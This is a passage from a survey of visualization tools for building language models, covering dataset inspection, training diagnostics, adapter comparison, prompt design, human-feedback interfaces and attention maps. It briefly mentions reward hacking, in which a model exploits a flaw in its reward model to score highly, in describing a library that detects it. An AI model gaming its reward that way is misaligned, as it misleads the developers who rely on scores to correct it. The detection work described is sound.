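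LinguisticLens lets the user compare texts by their words, parts of speech, grammatical relations or embeddings. To score similarity for the first three, it counts the sequences of one to three elements that two texts share and divides by the length of the longer text. It then clusters the texts and draws each cluster as a column, without any projection. Each word is a block colored by its part of speech, so a repeated construction appears as a repeated color pattern.

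Reif and colleagues tried the tool on two sets of 500 examples, each generated by Google's PaLM 2 model from five to ten handwritten ones. In the set of dialogue lines, they found many that began with "what is your favorite". In the set of music requests, they found too many of the form "nouns that sound like nouns". The repetition in "best music from the 90s" and "best music from the 70s" was useful, though, and the user wanted to add the missing decades. An automatic filter for near-duplicates could have deleted these decade requests.

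The case studies drew on conversations with Google staff who generate such data, but no domain experts took part, and nobody tested whether a cleaned dataset produced a better model. The interface works best for texts of fewer than ten tokens, far shorter than most training examples today. The problem remains relevant because, as *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, there is evidence that training on synthetic text can make a model's language less diverse.

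### Misleading correlations

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) deals with patterns that let a model guess the right answer without the skill a test is supposed to measure. Its main example is SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning on which simple models did suspiciously well. The test's creators took sentences from novels and essays, swapped words such as "inside" and "outside", and asked annotators whether the result still made sense.

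ShortcutLens searches the dataset for short templates, such as the word "left" directly after a noun. It scores each template on coverage, the number of sentences that match it, and productivity, the share of those sentences that have the most common label. The "left" template had a coverage of 143 and a productivity of 0.87, so about 124 of the sentences had the same label. In the test set, it matched 15 sentences, which all had the same label. The models got 96.3 percent of these right, compared with 69.2 percent on the whole test set.

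The tool arranges the templates on a UMAP plot, which seems unnecessary. Their positions depend only on productivity, coverage and the predicted label, so an ordinary scatterplot with two axes and two colors would show the same information without distortion. The plot also shows at most 300 templates.

Co-authors who build datasets carried out both case studies, and an appendix reports the effect of their fixes. Removing the 15 "left" sentences reduced the number of templates above the chosen thresholds from 232 to 211 and average accuracy from 69.24 to 68.72 percent. Jin and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign that the test is harder, but removing any 15 easy questions would lower the average.

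The second case is more informative because it tests the suspected weakness, though with only two sentences. CoLA is a set of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not, and those that fit a template built around "will" were usually grammatical. An expert suggested adding ungrammatical sentences that fit the template, such as "The men will all". After two were added, accuracy fell from 82.74 to 82.58 percent. The development set had 1,043 sentences, so a drop of this size is expected if the model got both new ones wrong.

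The paper underestimates how easily a template can meet its thresholds by chance. The CoLA search found 754 templates with a coverage of at least 10 and a productivity of at least 0.75. Since 69 percent of the development sentences are grammatical, ten sentences picked at random would reach that productivity more than a third of the time. Many of the 754 templates may be coincidences, and the tool's user has to recognize them.

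Jin and colleagues also interviewed eight outside experts, who tried the tool after a demonstration. All eight said it helped them explore shortcuts, and four asked for a way to edit the data in the tool. The study did not compare the tool with another or measure how many real shortcuts the experts found.

### Wrong labels

DataDebugger uses a t-SNE map to help find label errors. The map colors each training example by its label, so an orange point among blue ones is worth checking. In *Interactive correction of mislabeled training data*, Xiang, Ye and colleagues (2019) tested it on 37,497 clothing photographs in 14 classes. The labels came from sellers' descriptions, and only 61.73 percent were correct.

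If the map showed every item at once, too many points would overlap, so the tool builds it in levels, each with a quarter of the items of the level below. The tool is more likely to keep an item whose neighbors have different labels. The user zooms in on a suspicious area, looks at the photographs and confirms or corrects a few labels, which are then treated as trusted. An algorithm looks for small changes to the other labels so that a classifier trained on the result would predict the trusted labels correctly.

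A machine-learning expert chose 306 items from the map and checked them over four rounds, raising label accuracy to 75.02 percent. When the program chose the same number of items and the expert only verified them, accuracy reached 72.44 percent. In a separate experiment, 600 automatically chosen items gave 74.61 percent, so choosing from the map roughly halved the number of items that needed checking. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one expert who worked closely with the developers.

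The propagation step was less precise than the final accuracy suggests. Over the four rounds, it made 16,460 label changes for a net gain of about 4,980 correct labels. Many changes must have replaced one wrong label with another, made a correct label wrong or undone an earlier change. Fairly clean datasets need more care because a larger share of the changes can be wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which the team added label errors, 35 percent of the changes were wrong when 10 percent of the labels were wrong at the start, compared with 20 percent when 40 percent were.

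Xiang and colleagues also measured how much each step distorted the class structure, and the projection caused nearly all of the distortion. On a clothing sample, their distortion measure was 0.014 for the sampling and 0.48 for the t-SNE projection. Their sampling method kept 32 percent of the suspicious items as visible outliers, compared with roughly 20 to 22 percent for the alternatives, but most of these items were still missing from the top-level map.

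DataDebugger and ShortcutLens both need labeled data. Yang and colleagues expect such tools to transfer to adaptation data. This is plausible for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of examples, but the web text used in pretraining has no labels to correct.

### Larger collections

Embedding Atlas can draw far more points than these tools. In a test with synthetic data on an Apple M1 Pro computer, it drew 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. The graphics processor draws the points, and a database inside the browser filters them. For larger files, the database can run on a server. When points overlap too much, the tool can draw contour lines of their density.

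The test measured only drawing speed, not the time needed to compute the embeddings or the UMAP layout. Ren and colleagues also compared Embedding Atlas with five other tools, but they took the eight features for comparison from Embedding Atlas. They left a user study for later. Even 10 million points are few compared with a pretraining dataset. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain 3.2 billion documents, so a map of 10 million points would show about one document in 300.

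### Tracing an output to training text

OLMoTrace covers all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) because it starts from a question instead of drawing an overview of the data. The user selects an answer from an OLMo model, and the tool highlights the passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. Clicking a passage shows the documents that contain it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) makes this fast with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus is "to be or not to be" and the answer contains "to be or maybe", the answer's phrase falls between "to be" and "to be or not to be" in the list. The longest match must start at one of these two neighbors, so a single lookup finds "to be or". Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion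 positions take about 42 halvings. In practice, the tool splits the index into parts and searches them in parallel.

It repeats the lookup from every token of the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. To avoid highlighting common phrases, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match, then ranks all the retrieved documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer. On a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, finding the matches and documents took an average of 4.46 seconds across 98 conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens.

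The documents are only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five 1.43. The team then tuned the system using ratings from GPT-4o, which raised GPT-4o's average for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50. No person rated the final version, so part of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4o rates documents rather than greater relevance.

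Exact matching also misses small rewordings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks a match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on windows longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method on a score for ranking the true source near the top. These experiments were preliminary, and Liu and colleagues did not design OLMoTrace for this task, but paraphrasing a sentence would break exact matches in the same way.

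Like a similarity ranking, a verbatim match doesn't establish that the training text caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming it does. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, ten matching pages show that the claim was available during training, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

Influence methods address the causal question more directly by estimating how much each training example affected an output. They use the model's gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change its parameters. Liu and colleagues consider the classic version too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) presents a method that needs less compute and tests it on a smaller problem by fine-tuning a language model on a set of abstracts, finding the facts it learned in the process, and checking whether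 the method retrieves the abstracts that state them. Even this test measures whether a method finds text that states the fact, which may not be the text the model learned it from.

### The two empty cells

The 2023 survey had no example systems for two of its tasks, selecting data and merging data from several sources. Some tools now partly support selection. Embedding Atlas lets a user choose a region or a filtered group and export it, but doesn't measure whether the selection would train a better model. Reweighter, a tool by Yang, Guo and colleagues, comes closer to such a measure. It uses a smaller validation set to assign weights to training samples, and a weight near zero effectively leaves a sample out. It also draws the links between the two sets and lets the user adjust the validation samples to improve the weights. A quantitative evaluation and two case studies support the tool,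 but it addresses noisy labels and unbalanced classes rather than the choice of text for pretraining.

There is still no dedicated tool for merging datasets. In Embedding Atlas, a user can add a column naming each item's source and color the map by it, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a side-by-side view and proper support for comparing datasets. A curator would also need to know how much the sources overlap. For example, some sources in OLMo's later training data had already appeared in its pretraining data, so Liu and colleagues left the repeats out of OLMoTrace's search index. Overlapping colors on a UMAP plot could hint at this duplication, but measuring it would require comparing the documents themselves.

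## Views for training, fine-tuning, prompting and human feedback

Once the data are ready, developers train the model and then adapt it. Visualizations are especially useful at these stages because users can still act on what they see, for example by stopping a faulty run, choosing a different fine-tuned version or rewriting a prompt.

### Training speed

One processor cannot hold a large model and train it in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs with three methods combined. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a copy of the model and different examples to work on. Pipeline parallelism assigns some of the layers to each GPU, which passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside one layer among several GPUs. All three make GPUs wait for one another's results, so one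 faulty GPU can stall the whole cluster.

Some waiting occurs even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a developer splits a model into four stages, one per device, and divides each batch of training examples into eight smaller batches. If every stage needs one time slot per small batch, the forward pass looks like this, with the numbers 1 to 8 in the cells standing for the small batches:

| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
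|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| Device 2 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | |
| Device 3 | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| Device 4 | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In general, the last of m batches leaves the last of p stages after m + p − 1 slots. Each device works for m of those slots and is idle for p − 1, so the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). Here it is 3/11, or 27 percent. With 32 small batches it would be 3/35, or about 9 percent, although very small batches use each processor less efficiently. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, runs through the devices in reverse order. Its idle share is the same if it starts only after the forward pass has finished.

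*Visual Diagnostics of Parallel Performance in Training Large-Scale DNN Models* (Wei et al., 2024) adapts the Marey chart, a railway timetable with time on one axis, stations on the other and each train drawn as a slanting line. The adapted chart replaces the stations with devices and the trains with bands of work. It shows how long operations take, how much memory each device needs at its peak and how long data take to travel between devices. A linked computation graph draws the model's operations as nodes, with arrows from each operation to those that need its result, and shows how the developer has divided them among the devices.

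In such a chart, the idle time in the example appears as two empty triangles, one before the later devices start and one after the earlier devices finish. A slow device produces a different pattern: if device 3 needs 1.5 slots per batch, batches queue at device 3. The first batch starts as soon as device 2 finishes it, but the eighth waits 3.5 slots, so the lines from device 2 to device 3 become longer and flatter. Device 4 has regular gaps between batches, and the pass takes 15 slots instead of 11.

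Utilization figures alone would be misleading here, because the device that causes the delay looks the most productive. Device 3 is busy for 12 of the 15 slots, or 80 percent of the time, while the others are busy only 53 percent of the time. *Hotline Profiler* notes that many developers rely on utilization and time per training step, which give little insight into why training is slow.

Wei and colleagues evaluated their system with case studies, a user study and expert interviews, using a language model with 13 billion parameters and an image model. A bigger cluster would make the chart much harder to draw. At one row of pixels per device, 10,000 GPUs would need more than four 4K screens stacked vertically, so the system would have to combine rows, which could hide a single slow device.

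A timeline shows when an operation ran but not what limited its speed. The bar looks the same whether the processor is short of computing power or waiting for data from memory. *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) addresses this by showing the amount of computation and memory traffic in each phase of a workload. The usual alternative, a roofline chart, plots the speed of a computation against the number of calculations it makes per byte of data. Points for very short phases overlap, and a single point for the whole run hides the differences between phases.

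Much of the recent work comes from companies that run large clusters. Huawei's *GUI Description*, part of the guide to its MindStudio Insight software, lists a graph of the parallelization strategy, a pipeline chart and a breakdown of computation and communication time. Huawei recommends looking for slow processors with a heatmap of the selected measurements, especially communication time. Communication time is easy to misread because an exchange of results can finish only when the last processor is ready. The fast processors therefore record long communication times, mostly spent waiting, while the slow one records a short time.

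Other systems look for problems while the job is running. In HPCClusterScape, an earlier monitor by Park, Cho and colleagues (2023), users set rules for acceptable values and click on a workload to inspect the machines behind a violation. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is for platforms where many customers share the hardware, and it treats each customer's training job as a black box. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues) is an online troubleshooting system from Alibaba. Nobody can watch every device at this scale, so a program has to alert operators to problems, and the charts mainly help them find the cause.

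### Diagnosis during a run

A fast training run can still produce a bad model. Standard monitors such as TensorBoard plot accuracy and loss, a measure of prediction error, during training. Yang and colleagues consider these curves too abstract to explain why a model performs badly. A sudden rise in loss could come from a damaged batch of data, an unsuitable learning rate or a hardware fault, and the curve might look much the same in each case.

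A smooth loss curve can also hide a failure. Suppose 5 percent of the training text is program code. During part of training, the loss on code rises from 1.0 to 1.5, while the loss on everything else falls from 2.50 to 2.45. The average falls from 2.425 to about 2.40, so the chart shows steady progress while the model gets much worse at code. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of data would reveal this, but only if the developer had made code its own category.

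To find the cause, a developer needs to see which examples the model handles badly and what happens inside it as it processes them. Storing all the internal values for later is not practical. The largest Apertus model computes 655 million embedding values for 1,000 tokens, which take up 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. A training step on 4 million tokens would therefore produce more than 5 terabytes, and a long run has many thousands of steps.

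In *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons against recording first and analyzing later. Moving so much data slows training, and the analysis comes too late to stop a run with bad settings. Their framework reduces the data where training takes place and sends only the extracted features to a live display, so the developer can intervene. In case studies, it helped deep learning experts improve their models and work more efficiently.

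The drawback is that somebody has to decide beforehand what to extract, so the program may discard the evidence of an unexpected failure. Saving copies of the model at regular intervals can limit this risk. The developer can then return to the last good copy and repeat the suspicious stretch of training with more detailed recording.

### Comparing two adapters

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that don't show up in its test score, and users often have several versions to choose from. Many of these are adapters, small modules that a developer inserts into a model and trains while leaving the original parameters unchanged. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for comparing two BERT adapters at a time. The public AdapterHub repository had almost 400 adapters at the time the tool was built.

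The tool takes two word lists, such as male and female pronouns, and a set of words to examine, such as first names. It computes an embedding for every word and compares embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then plots each name on a chart, using the name's average similarity to the male pronouns as one coordinate and its average similarity to the female pronouns as the other. Suppose that with one adapter, a name has a similarity of 0.60 to the male pronouns and 0.50 to the female pronouns, so it falls on the male side of the diagonal. With another adapter, both similarities are 0.55, so the name falls on the diagonal. Because the axes mean the same thing for both adapters, the tool can draw both results in one chart, with outlines for the first and filled areas for the second.

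This does not work for two separate projections, because a method such as PCA may rotate or flip one map relative to the other. The tool instead finds each word's ten nearest neighbors on each map and counts how many appear on both. Small, dark rectangles mark words whose neighbors have changed. Because the tool finds these neighbors on the flat maps, an error in either projection can look like a difference between the adapters. One solution is to fit a projection once and use its axes for both models. *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) derives such axes from a model's representations of 1,100 English inputs and finds that adapters for new languages largely preserve the structure of the underlying model.

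A third view compares the predictions of two adapters that classify sentences as positive or negative. For each word, it plots the share of sentences with that word that each adapter labels negative. Sevastjanova and colleagues included it because a difference between embeddings may have no effect on a model's predictions.

In the main case study, the result depended on how the researchers obtained the embeddings. An earlier test, which used embeddings of single words with no sentence around them, had suggested that an adapter trained to remove gender bias had reversed it instead. When the tool plotted such embeddings, most first names, even male ones, were closer to the female pronouns, and so were the names of countries. The researchers then averaged each word's embedding over up to 300 sentences from Yelp reviews. Male and female names were still separate in the original BERT model, but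 the separation disappeared with the adapter.

Sevastjanova and colleagues conclude that the reversal was an artifact of giving isolated words to a model trained on sentences, which seems right. They also conclude that the adapter eliminated the gender information, but the charts don't establish this. A classifier trained on the embeddings might still recover a name's gender from differences that neither view shows.

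The tool also revealed some understandable confusions. For example, an adapter trained to recognize names placed Chad and Jordan closer to people than to countries. The evaluation is thin, because the two language experts in the case studies were co-authors who had helped define what the tool should do.

### Comparing a model with a knowledge graph

Word lists can show what a fine-tuned model associates with a word, but not whether it uses the right knowledge to answer a question. *CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines what knowledge a model uses to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday facts. It uses ConceptNet, a graph of words connected by relations such as "is used for" and "is located at", as a reference. The model studied, UnifiedQA, answered 71 percent of 1,221 questions correctly.

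In one question, a man wants air conditioning while he watches the game on Saturday, and the model has to choose where he probably is. The system first looks up the question's words and phrases in ConceptNet and keeps those that connect "air conditioning" to the correct answer, "house", in at most two steps. It then uses SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to the model's answer by comparing results with and without it. Finally, it compares the two sets of words, and a low overlap suggests that the model relied on something else. In a group of questions with low accuracy, for example, the most influential words included "a", "the" and "you".

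For the air-conditioning question, the model ignored "watch the game" and chose "movie theatre". A study participant suspected that the model simply associated watching with movies, and tested this by changing the wording several times. The model kept choosing "movie theatre", even for television and live shows. This test is better evidence than the overlap alone because the participant changed the input and observed the result.

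The system also tests whether the model has learned a relation in general. It fits a matrix W to the questions the model answered correctly, minimizing the squared error of XW − Y, where X contains the input embeddings and Y the output embeddings. It then applies W to all the questions and plots the results next to the answers. If the two sets of clusters match for a relation such as "is located at", the model has probably learned that relation.

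A mismatch is harder to interpret because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the model may represent a relation in a way that no single matrix can capture. Fitting W only to correct answers is also somewhat circular. A relation the model often gets right supplies more of the examples, so it should match better for that reason alone.

Users can also correct the model's errors in the tool. One participant selected questions about the causes of emotions, and a second network adjusted UnifiedQA's parameters to correct the answers. This fixed all of them, but overall accuracy fell from 71.01 to 70.93 percent, a difference of one question. If the overall score included the selected questions, the edit must have made one more answer wrong than it fixed.

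Ten language researchers and practitioners tried the system for about an hour each. Their average ratings were 4.4 out of 5 both for how well it helped them infer the model's reasoning and for their confidence in their findings. Wang and colleagues did not check whether those findings were right or compare the system with a simpler tool. Participants spent 63 percent of their time in the overview and found the view that compares the two sets of words the hardest to understand. Some of their most useful discoveries were about the test itself. For example, on a question about the source of seaweed, "sea" was marked wrong because the official answer was "ocean".

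ConceptNet is an unusually good match for these questions because the people who wrote them started from its entries. An outside expert found that it covered the necessary knowledge for 91 of 100 sampled questions. It is less useful for subjects such as the order of events, and no comparable graph exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Prompt wording

Prompting adapts a model without changing its parameters. In 2022, small changes in wording could have large effects, and people usually found a good prompt by trial and error. *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PromptIDE, which makes the search more systematic.

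The user writes a template with up to three variables and lists several wordings for each. For example, four openings, three task descriptions and two endings would produce 24 prompts. The tool runs all of them on up to 20 examples with known answers and shows each prompt as a card with a bar showing the number of correct answers. It adds one example at a time and keeps the best cards at the top, so the user can stop early. The user then refines a promising prompt and tests it on 100 examples. A confusion matrix shows which answers the model mixes up.

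To choose an answer, the tool calculates how likely the model is to write each option. It averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, since adding them up would favor short answers. Suppose "Sports" is a single token with probability 0.2, and another answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. "Sports" has the higher sum (−1.61 versus −1.82), but the longer answer has the higher average (−0.61 versus −1.61), so the tool chooses it.

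The tool also lists the tokens the model itself ranked highest. Early users found this list especially helpful. In a test on news articles, the model often confused the category "Technology" with others. The list showed that the model ranked the word "Science" higher, and changing the label to "Science" improved the results substantially. In a reading test with answers A to D, the model often predicted E. The researchers found that the model's training data included questions with up to eight choices.

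In another case, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Different prompts got between 10 and 14 of 20 examples right, or 50 to 70 percent. Chance could explain much of that range. A prompt with a true accuracy of 60 percent would get 14 or more right about a quarter of the time, and 10 or fewer about as often. With dozens of prompts on the screen, the top one is likely to be there partly by luck, so the second test on 100 new examples is essential.

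The same case raises doubts about what a good score means. A misleading prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct did better than one that asked whether the first sentence implied the second. When the researchers removed the question marks, the sensible prompts did better, so the model had apparently been reacting to the punctuation.

Strobelt et al. report feedback from two colleagues but did not run a controlled study. The two colleagues liked the lists of top tokens and the previews of prompt variations, and wanted a clearer indication of how many variables the tool allowed. Strobelt et al. also observed that people tended to ignore the more complex charts.

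### Choosing examples and linking prompts

A prompt can also include examples of the task. To have a model turn dates into a standard format, a user might include "Oct. 23, 1999" with the result "1999-10-23". Knowing which cases are missing is difficult. Most people would remember ordinary dates, but some would forget holidays or years written out in words.

*ScatterShot* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) searches a set of unlabeled texts for such gaps. It compares the inputs and outputs of the existing examples to find the phrases that matter for the task, such as "today", and groups the remaining texts by similar phrases. This avoids a weakness of ordinary embeddings, which placed "Took a photo today" closer to a sentence about photos on Flickr than to one about today's yoga class.

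The program then decides which clusters to show. If a cluster has n texts, the user has seen m of them and the model handled k of those correctly, its priority in round i is

(1 − k/m) × ln n + √(ln i / m).

The first part is large for big clusters with many errors, and the second is large for clusters the user has rarely seen. Suppose that in round 6 a cluster of 19 holiday texts has produced two errors in two attempts. Its priority is 2.94 + 0.95 = 3.89. A cluster of 150 texts with words like "today" has produced five correct answers in five attempts, so its priority is 0 + 0.60 = 0.60. The small cluster therefore comes first, although a random sample would mostly contain texts from the large one.

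The user sees five texts at a time, each with the model's suggested output and with additions and deletions marked in color. The user corrects the mistakes and chooses which texts to add to the prompt as examples. Once the model is doing well, the program tests each new text with the examples in three different orders. If all three outputs agree, the program treats the output as correct and doesn't show the text to the user. This saves work but also hides any mistake the model makes consistently.

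In a simulation with GPT-3, ScatterShot raised the F1 score for standardizing dates from 66.8 with random selection to 70.9. In a second task, turning a question and its answer into an equivalent yes-or-no question, it raised the score for similarity to reference answers from 74.3 to 80.0. A program with more than 1,000 lines of handwritten rules scored 78.4.

Ten graduate students also tried the second task. They all first chose examples by hand. One group then used the interface with randomly selected texts and then the full version, while the other used the two versions in the opposite order. Everyone kept their examples from one step to the next.

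| Order of the last two steps | By hand | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, then ScatterShot | not stated | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| ScatterShot, then random selection | 61.8 | 75.4 | 74.9 |

Most of the improvement came with the second step, after which the two groups scored almost the same, although one had seen random texts and the other texts from ScatterShot's clusters. Being able to see and correct the model's outputs, together with the extra examples, mattered much more than the clusters. ScatterShot's selection did help people find useful texts. They added 81 percent of the texts they inspected with ScatterShot and 48 percent with random selection. Seven of the ten participants worked out roughly how the program chose its texts, although the interface never showed them the clusters. Some said that knowing the method would have helped them judge the prompt's quality,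 which is an argument for displaying the clusters as well as using them.

AI Chains, which Yang and colleagues describe, lets users split a task that is too complicated for one prompt into a sequence of calls to a language model, built from eight basic operations. To turn customer complaints into an action plan, for example, one call might split the text into separate problems, a second might suggest a solution for each, and a third might combine the solutions. The interface draws the calls as a linked structure and shows what passes between them. If a suggestion is poor, the user can rewrite that prompt, edit the intermediate text or rearrange the chain. With a single long prompt, the user would see only the final plan and have to guess where it went wrong.

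Current models need much less careful wording than the 3-billion-parameter model behind PromptIDE, so a display of 24 phrasings is less useful than it was. Testing on examples with known answers is still useful, particularly for checking whether an existing prompt works on a new model. The problem ScatterShot addresses also remains, because users cannot tell even a capable model how to handle unusual cases they have never thought of. Showing intermediate steps may have become more important, since models now carry out long sequences of actions that nobody specified in advance.

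### Human feedback

For some goals, such as a helpful tone, people can more easily choose the better of two answers than write an instruction or a correct example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices to train a model. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score outputs in a way that predicts their choices. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs with higher scores.

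The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 0.88. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another. The reward model also learns from careless or biased choices as readily as from good ones.

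In the standard procedure, people see one pair at a time and cannot choose which outputs to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets them compare whole groups. A circular chart arranges the outputs, which are short videos of simulated robots, in a hierarchy of similar movements. Clicking on an outer segment selects a group. The user can remove videos that don't belong and then decide which of two groups is better. Colored lines across the circle show earlier comparisons, and gray lines mark suggested new ones where three reward models disagree most about the scores.

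Kompatscher and colleagues also tried scatterplots made with PCA and t-SNE, but users would have had to find and outline the groups themselves. In ten test cases, the movements' true rewards were more similar within groups from the hierarchy than within clusters from either type of plot.

One judgment about two groups yields several preferences. For groups of five and eight videos, the system draws eight pairs so that every video appears at least once. In the researchers' tests, using all 40 possible pairs often left the robots stuck with mediocre behavior.

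The main evidence is a simulation in which programs replaced the human judges, with five runs in each of six environments. After the researchers put rewards from the environments on a common scale, the final reward was 69 percent higher with interactive group comparison than with pairwise comparison. The simulated judges also supplied more preferences when they compared groups, so the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of preferences.

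| Method | Preferences supplied | Gain over pairs | Score with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by the program | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the program | 1,209 | 41% (p = 0.11) | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by the simulated user | 690 | 69% (p = 0.009) | 0.92 |

With equal numbers of preferences, the interactive method's advantage over pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078). Groups chosen by the program did significantly worse than pairs. The benefit of groups therefore came from collecting more preferences and choosing good comparisons, not from grouping itself. The simulated user had an unrealistic advantage in choosing comparisons because it selected groups by their true rewards, which a real person would have to judge from the videos.

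Kompatscher and colleagues also tested the interface with human experts, who supplied 86.7 percent more preferences than when they compared pairs. Some of that increase comes from counting several preferences per judgment. In a demonstration by the researchers themselves, 34 minutes of work produced 1,032 preferences, enough to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip.

It is unclear how well comparing groups would work for language models. A person can quickly see which robot fell over in eight short videos, but comparing two groups of eight essays means reading all sixteen. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites several other feedback interfaces, including DxHF, which is for language models and uses interactive decomposition to give people smaller pieces to judge rather than larger groups.

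### Inspecting the reward model

Even careful feedback can produce a reward model that scores answers on the wrong basis, such as by favoring longer ones. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 400,000 preferences. For each of several dimensions of preference, it finds the center of the model's associated internal representations, then plots how far a new prompt-answer pair lies from that center. The paper interprets a shorter distance as a sign that the score depends more on that dimension. Some pairs were far from all the centers, so the basis for their scores remains unknown.

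Such a plot could help a developer find answers that the chosen dimensions don't explain, for a person to read. But it doesn't establish what the reward model relied on. An answer might lie near the center for helpfulness because it resembles other helpful answers, even though its length determines its score.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that can test such explanations. Given a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, it estimates how much each component of the reward model contributed to the difference in scores, and plots the ten largest contributions. It then changes the components' activations and plots the ten with the largest measured effect. If a component ranks high in the first plot but has little effect when the library changes its activations, the estimate was misleading. The library can also scan an answer for signs of reward hacking, in which a model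 gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

*UNIPO* (2026) is a teaching tool for the last step, training the original model on these scores. It explains a family of reinforcement learning algorithms through three linked views, which connect the overall course of training to the calculation for each token. This connection is useful because a reward often applies to a whole answer, while the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. If an answer with one false sentence still gets a high score, training can make the tokens of that sentence more likely too.

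## Attention maps and what they can show

Attention weights are among the easiest internal values of a model to draw. For each input, every attention head produces a table with tokens along both sides, and each row adds up to 1. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the largest weights explain the model's answer.

### Computing a heatmap

A head multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values carry the information that moves between them. The score for token i drawing on token j is

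sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix W_O that restores the original size of the embeddings:

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O.

When αᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that token i "attends to" token j.

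An invented head with d = 4, and so √d = 2, processes the sentence "Dogs often bark". The keys of the three words are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), and the query of "bark" is (2, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √d gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model like GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "often" has only two scores. If its query is (1, 0, 0, 0), those scores are 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

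| Query | Dogs | often | bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.00 | – | – |
| often | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| bark | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A heatmap colors each cell of the attention matrix by weight. BertViz, introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), popularized another display, which shows the sentence in two columns and draws lines between them, darker for larger weights. The paper used BertViz on BERT and GPT-2 to look for bias and to find heads relevant to a task.

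Both displays leave out the values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits a head into a query-key circuit, which sets where information comes from, and an output-value circuit, which sets what the head passes on. A heatmap shows only the query-key circuit. Each heatmap also covers a single input, so a user has to look through many of them one at a time to learn what a head usually does.

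### AttentionViz

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys themselves. The tool runs 200 sentences through a model and collects about 10,000 queries and keys for each head. It uses t-SNE, UMAP or PCA to place each head's queries and keys in one scatterplot, and arranges the plots for all 144 heads in a grid. Clicking on a plot enlarges it, and clicking on a point shows the attention lines for the sentence it came from.

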